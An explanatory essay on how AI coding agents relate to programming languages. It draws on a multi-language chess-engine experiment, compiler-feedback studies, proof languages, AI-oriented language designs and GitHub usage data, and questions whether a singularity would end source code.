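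Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

gives the share of the points that the stronger player should win, with a draw worth half a point. That is 64 percent for a lead of 100 points, 76 percent for 200 and 91 percent for 400. A rating means something only in relation to a set of opponents, so Acher and Jézéquel tested the engines against the same five programs of known strength. Some engines lost every game to those five, so the researchers also had the engines play one another and calculated ratings from all the games together.

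The agents built at least one working engine in every language, including several in which the researchers found no earlier engine of similar scope. The table lists the best engine that the agents built from scratch in each of 12 languages. The costs are calculated at the same rates for every model, $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written, so they differ from what the companies would have charged.

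| Language | Elo rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 2096 ± 132 | $2 |
| Rust | 1989 ± 105 | $103 |
| Ruby | 1753 ± 55 | $48 |
| C++ | 1709 ± 111 | $114 |
| Python | 1616 ± 55 | $40 |
| C | 1440 ± 193 | unknown |
| Assembly | 1403 ± 196 | $66 |
| COBOL | 1365 ± 80 | $474 |
| Brainfuck (partly Python) | 1299 ± 94 | $235 |
| Lean | 1271 ± 75 | $175 |
| APL | 686 ± 205 | $156 |
| SQL | 523 ± 297 | unknown |

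The better of the two TeX engines has no rating because it takes more than 30 seconds per move and lost its games on time.

Two translations give the clearest sign that the language itself matters. An agent rewrote the winning Java engine in Rust and in COBOL, keeping the design. The Rust version reached an Elo rating of 1922 ± 106 and the COBOL version 1404 ± 69. With that gap, the Rust version should win about 95 percent of the points in a match between them.

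Cost was less closely related to language. Engines in mainstream languages cost a median of about $40, and those in COBOL and Brainfuck cost between about $60 and $480. But the winning Java engine took three prompts and cost $2, and one in Rocq, a language for writing proofs, cost $1.49 and reached about 1500. The Rust translation cost $472, more than the COBOL one at $344. Acher and Jézéquel think cost depended mainly on how often an agent went back to test and repair its engine.

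The assembly engine is the closest thing in the study to Musk's idea, though a small part of it is in C. Programmers write assembly mainly for speed, but this engine did no better than the two in C, which were rated 1440 and 1402. The agent had estimated the assembly engine's rating at 2481. Against an opponent with that rating, the engine would be expected to score about one point in 500 games.

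Bad estimates like this were common because the agents played too few test games and played them too fast. The errors did harm because the agents used the estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. When the researchers repeated the work on one of the C engines with a better strength test, its rating (based on all games) rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30. That gain, made without changing the language, is almost three quarters of the gap between the Rust and COBOL translations.

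Raw speed also mattered less than one might expect. The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions a second, compared with about 20,000 in Ruby, yet the best Ruby engine finished more than 300 points above both C engines and slightly ahead of both C++ engines.

Acher and Jézéquel don't claim to rank the languages by their effect, because most languages had only one or two runs, the models were more proficient in some languages than others, and the sessions varied in length and luck. The finding that agents can work in all 17 languages is much firmer, because one success per language is enough to prove it. It supports part of Musk's view, since agents clearly don't need a language that suits the job, although they tend to do better, and for less money, when they have one.

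### What a language does for an agent

A Brainfuck program has to move through memory one cell at a time, so it can't directly look up which piece is on a given square. The agent therefore prepared a separate route to each of the 64 squares. In the engine that Claude Code built, each board lookup takes about 20,000 characters, and the whole file has 5.6 million. The agent wrote about 7,400 lines of Python to generate this code, much as agents did in the earlier experiment on awkward languages.

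Languages also come with libraries, collections of code that other people have written and tested. When Acher asked for an engine in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, Codex at first used a Python chess library for the actual computation. In Rust, it used an existing package for the rules of chess. Both broke the terms of the study, but in an ordinary project, using a good library is usually the right decision. A binary can also use libraries, but without a compiler and linker the agent would have to connect them itself.

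Some of a language's advantage is just that models are familiar with it. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, which is popular with researchers but much rarer than the others. The models solved about the same number of problems in each language, except that Google's small Gemma model did much worse in OCaml. But all five wrote 28 to 69 percent more text in OCaml than in Python. On one problem, Gemma had the right algorithm from the start but went through 14 failed versions before it fixed an error in its OCaml.

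Wu and colleagues suspect that training data explains much of this. One large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Developers could overcome a shortage of binaries by compiling existing programs, which would produce as much machine code for training as they wanted.

Compiler feedback is harder to replace. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) measured what a compiler adds by having 16 fairly small models (135 million to 70 billion parameters) write C programs for 699 tasks. Each model had a single attempt in one condition and up to five in the other, where it received any compiler error message before trying again.

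The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gained the most, rising from 18.0 to 97.4 percent. That put it ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 without a compiler, at 92.0 percent. Mistakes that produce a clear error message, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, became much rarer.

A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 in each condition. With the compiler, the number of plainly wrong programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16, a difference that could be due to chance. So compiler messages mostly help a model produce something that runs, and the agent still needs tests to find out whether it works.

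A processor catches far fewer mistakes than a compiler. In a language with strict types, the compiler rejects a program that multiplies a price by a customer's name. In a binary, both are just numbers, so the processor multiplies them without reporting an error. Willison wrote in February 2026 that, after more than 25 years as a programmer, he was coming round to strict types. He used to avoid them because they slowed him down, but now an agent writes the code for him.

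### Proofs as code

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it may need less help from a compiler. It would still need an exact language for proofs, because a proof has to convince someone else.

In Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, a theorem works like a data type, and a proof is a program that produces a value of that type. A very short example is

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

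The part before `:=` states the theorem, and the part after it is the proof. Here `rfl` has Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the line, just as a compiler rejects a type error.

AI agents have produced several enormous proofs of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took dozens of agents 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents spent 24 days on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. They found mistakes in the published arguments, but few were serious.

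These proofs are some of the most difficult work that AI has done, and they consist of source code. Hardly anyone will read them from beginning to end, which fits the prediction that people will stop reading code. But somebody still has to read the statement of each theorem, as with the Riemann proof.

### Features that exist for human readers

Today's programming languages arguably suit people better than agents. In *Beyond Human-Readable*, Ustynov (2026) points out that programmers split their work into many small files because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. An agent can take in much more, but has to open every file separately. In his example, a typical Java web service needs about 170 lines in at least eight files to handle one kind of request, and only about 18 of those lines do the actual work.

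Ustynov's own experiment counts against the idea that agents should write in something much more compressed. He wrote out 200 log entries from an imaginary online shop in several formats and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same five questions about each version. Replacing words with abbreviations made the file 17 percent shorter, but the whole session used 67 percent more tokens because the model had to work out what the abbreviations meant. The model answered all the questions correctly with or without the abbreviations.

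The test used only one model and one session per format, and it involved reading a log rather than changing a program. Still, it suggests that descriptive names, most of which are usually missing from a binary, are useful to models as well as to people.

平田 (2026) reports in *GitHubで人気の言語ランキング「PythonがTypeScriptに抜かれた」ことの意味* that the designers of the two most active languages on GitHub disagree about how far to adapt them to AI. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, sees no need to rush into changing it because he expects AI to adapt to people. Anders Hejlsberg, the lead architect of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, thinks types have become more important. He said AI may make things up when asked to convert half a million lines of code, but types let people and agents check the result.

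### Languages designed for AI

Several programmers have begun to design languages for models to write. In January 2026 Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, released NanoLang, which makes tests compulsory and translates programs into C. Willison (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program in NanoLang, and the first attempt did not compile. He then gave the program to Claude Code, which got it working using the compiler's output and the project's examples. A new language therefore makes an agent's work harder, but not necessarily much harder.

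*Vera* has no variable names. A program refers to a value by its type and how recently it appeared, so `@Int.0` is the latest whole number and `@Int.1` is the one before. Each function must also state what it requires and guarantees. For example, a division function can require a nonzero divisor. The guarantees should help agents for the same reason that types do, but leaving out names is risky if Ustynov is right.

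*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes Adam Burke's language notlob, in which each file combines a prose explanation with the code and its tests, so that an agent finds everything it needs in one place. The code itself is in Haskell, Python or TypeScript. Vercel Labs has also released Zero, an experimental language whose compiler output is intended mainly for agents (InfoQ, *Vercel Labs Ships Zero*, 2026).

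*Djinnlang* (2026) comes closest to getting rid of code as people know it. The programmer writes only a specification. A language model inside the compiler writes the program, along with proofs that the program meets the specification and that the specification is unambiguous. Nobody has to read the generated code, and the compiler can replace it at any time. This approach is still expensive. It also supports Parnas's old complaint about automatic programming, because writing a specification that exact is programming. The paper concludes that the distinction between specification languages and programming languages "essentially disappears".

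Agents can design languages too. In one of the chess experiments, Codex invented a small language called Gambit for writing chess engines, and a program to translate it into C++. The Gambit engine reached a rating of 1622 ± 68, close to the ratings of engines that agents wrote directly in C++.

All of these projects could replace Python or C for some tasks, but each relies on a notation with exact rules that other software can run, translate or check. They also start with few libraries and very little training data. Burke leaves the evaluation of notlob to future work, and it is too early to say whether agents do better in any of these languages than in Python.

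### What agents write in 2026

So far, agents have mostly made already popular languages more popular. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, reported that agents opened more than 40 percent of its pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Agents opened 110 million pull requests that September (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

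TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript on GitHub in August 2025, according to GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, and has stayed in first place. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* reports that between September 2025 and September 2026 TypeScript gained 3.62 million monthly contributors, Python 3.23 million and JavaScript 1.82 million. Rust doubled, the fastest growth in percentage terms.

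Surveys of programmers give a different order because they measure which languages people use at all. @IT's *2026年「よく使うプログラミング言語」ランキングTOP 10* reports that JavaScript leads the Stack Overflow survey with 62 percent, followed by Python with 58 and TypeScript with 44. In the survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, Python has passed JavaScript for the first time, by 65 percent to 59.

GitHub says TypeScript has risen because people who work with agents prefer languages that make the output easy to check. Among projects started in 2026, TypeScript is the main language in 35 percent of those with signs of agent use and 24 percent of those without. Among older projects, the figures are 27 and 17 percent. TypeScript has therefore gained about as much in projects without signs of agent use as in those with them, though some of the projects without signs may have used agents that left no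 trace.

Types can't be the whole explanation. GitHub detects AI in about 40 to 44 percent of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but only 21 to 34 percent in Java, C# and C++. Python makes types optional, while Java, C# and C++ all require them. A likelier reason is that companies have a lot of old, important software in those three languages and are slower to let agents change it. In 2025 the number of AI-generated projects that used Bash, a language for controlling a computer with text commands, rose by 206 percent. Bash has almost no types, but many programmers find it unpleasant to write and can now leave it to agents.

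When nobody specifies a language, agents choose from a narrower range than people do, and they pick TypeScript most often. If this continues, people may use fewer languages. The chess study gives a reason to expect the opposite, since agents made it practical to build something substantial in a language that people rarely use for that purpose.

### Would a singularity end programming languages?

Even if the singularity has arrived in the loose sense in which Altman and Musk use the word, it has not made programming languages obsolete. By July 2026 both had said that we were in the singularity, and two months later agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub. Musk, who had announced the singularity in January, still expected coding to last until about the end of the year.

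Some of the reasons for using a programming language would weaken in Good's version, where a machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including programming. The machine could learn any notation quickly, so the amount of training data would hardly matter. It could also write its own libraries, and it would make few mistakes for a compiler to catch.

Other reasons to keep programming languages don't depend on the machine's limitations. Different chips would still need different binaries, and source code would still take less computing to write and revise than binaries. If thousands of copies of the machine worked on one system, they would need an exact record of what each part was supposed to do. People who didn't fully trust the machine would have more reason than they do now to demand proofs whose statements they could read.

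Such a machine would therefore probably still use exact notations for much of its work, though it might invent them itself, and people might be unable to follow them. A programmer who has spent a career on Python and C could fairly call that the end of programming languages as we know them. But it would differ from the end Musk described, in which AI turns a request directly into a binary.

Programs might also become unnecessary if trained networks did the work directly, as Welsh expected. That would end programming languages more completely than AI-written binaries would, but it doesn't require a singularity, and a singularity wouldn't necessarily bring it about.

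Vinge's sense of "singularity" doesn't support Musk's claim either. If people have to discard their models of the future, they also have to discard the forecast that source code will disappear.

The disappearance of source code would not show that a singularity had arrived. A company could already sell a tool that has an agent write a program in C, compiles it and deletes the source code. Customers would describe what they wanted and receive a binary, but the tool would not make AI any better at improving itself.
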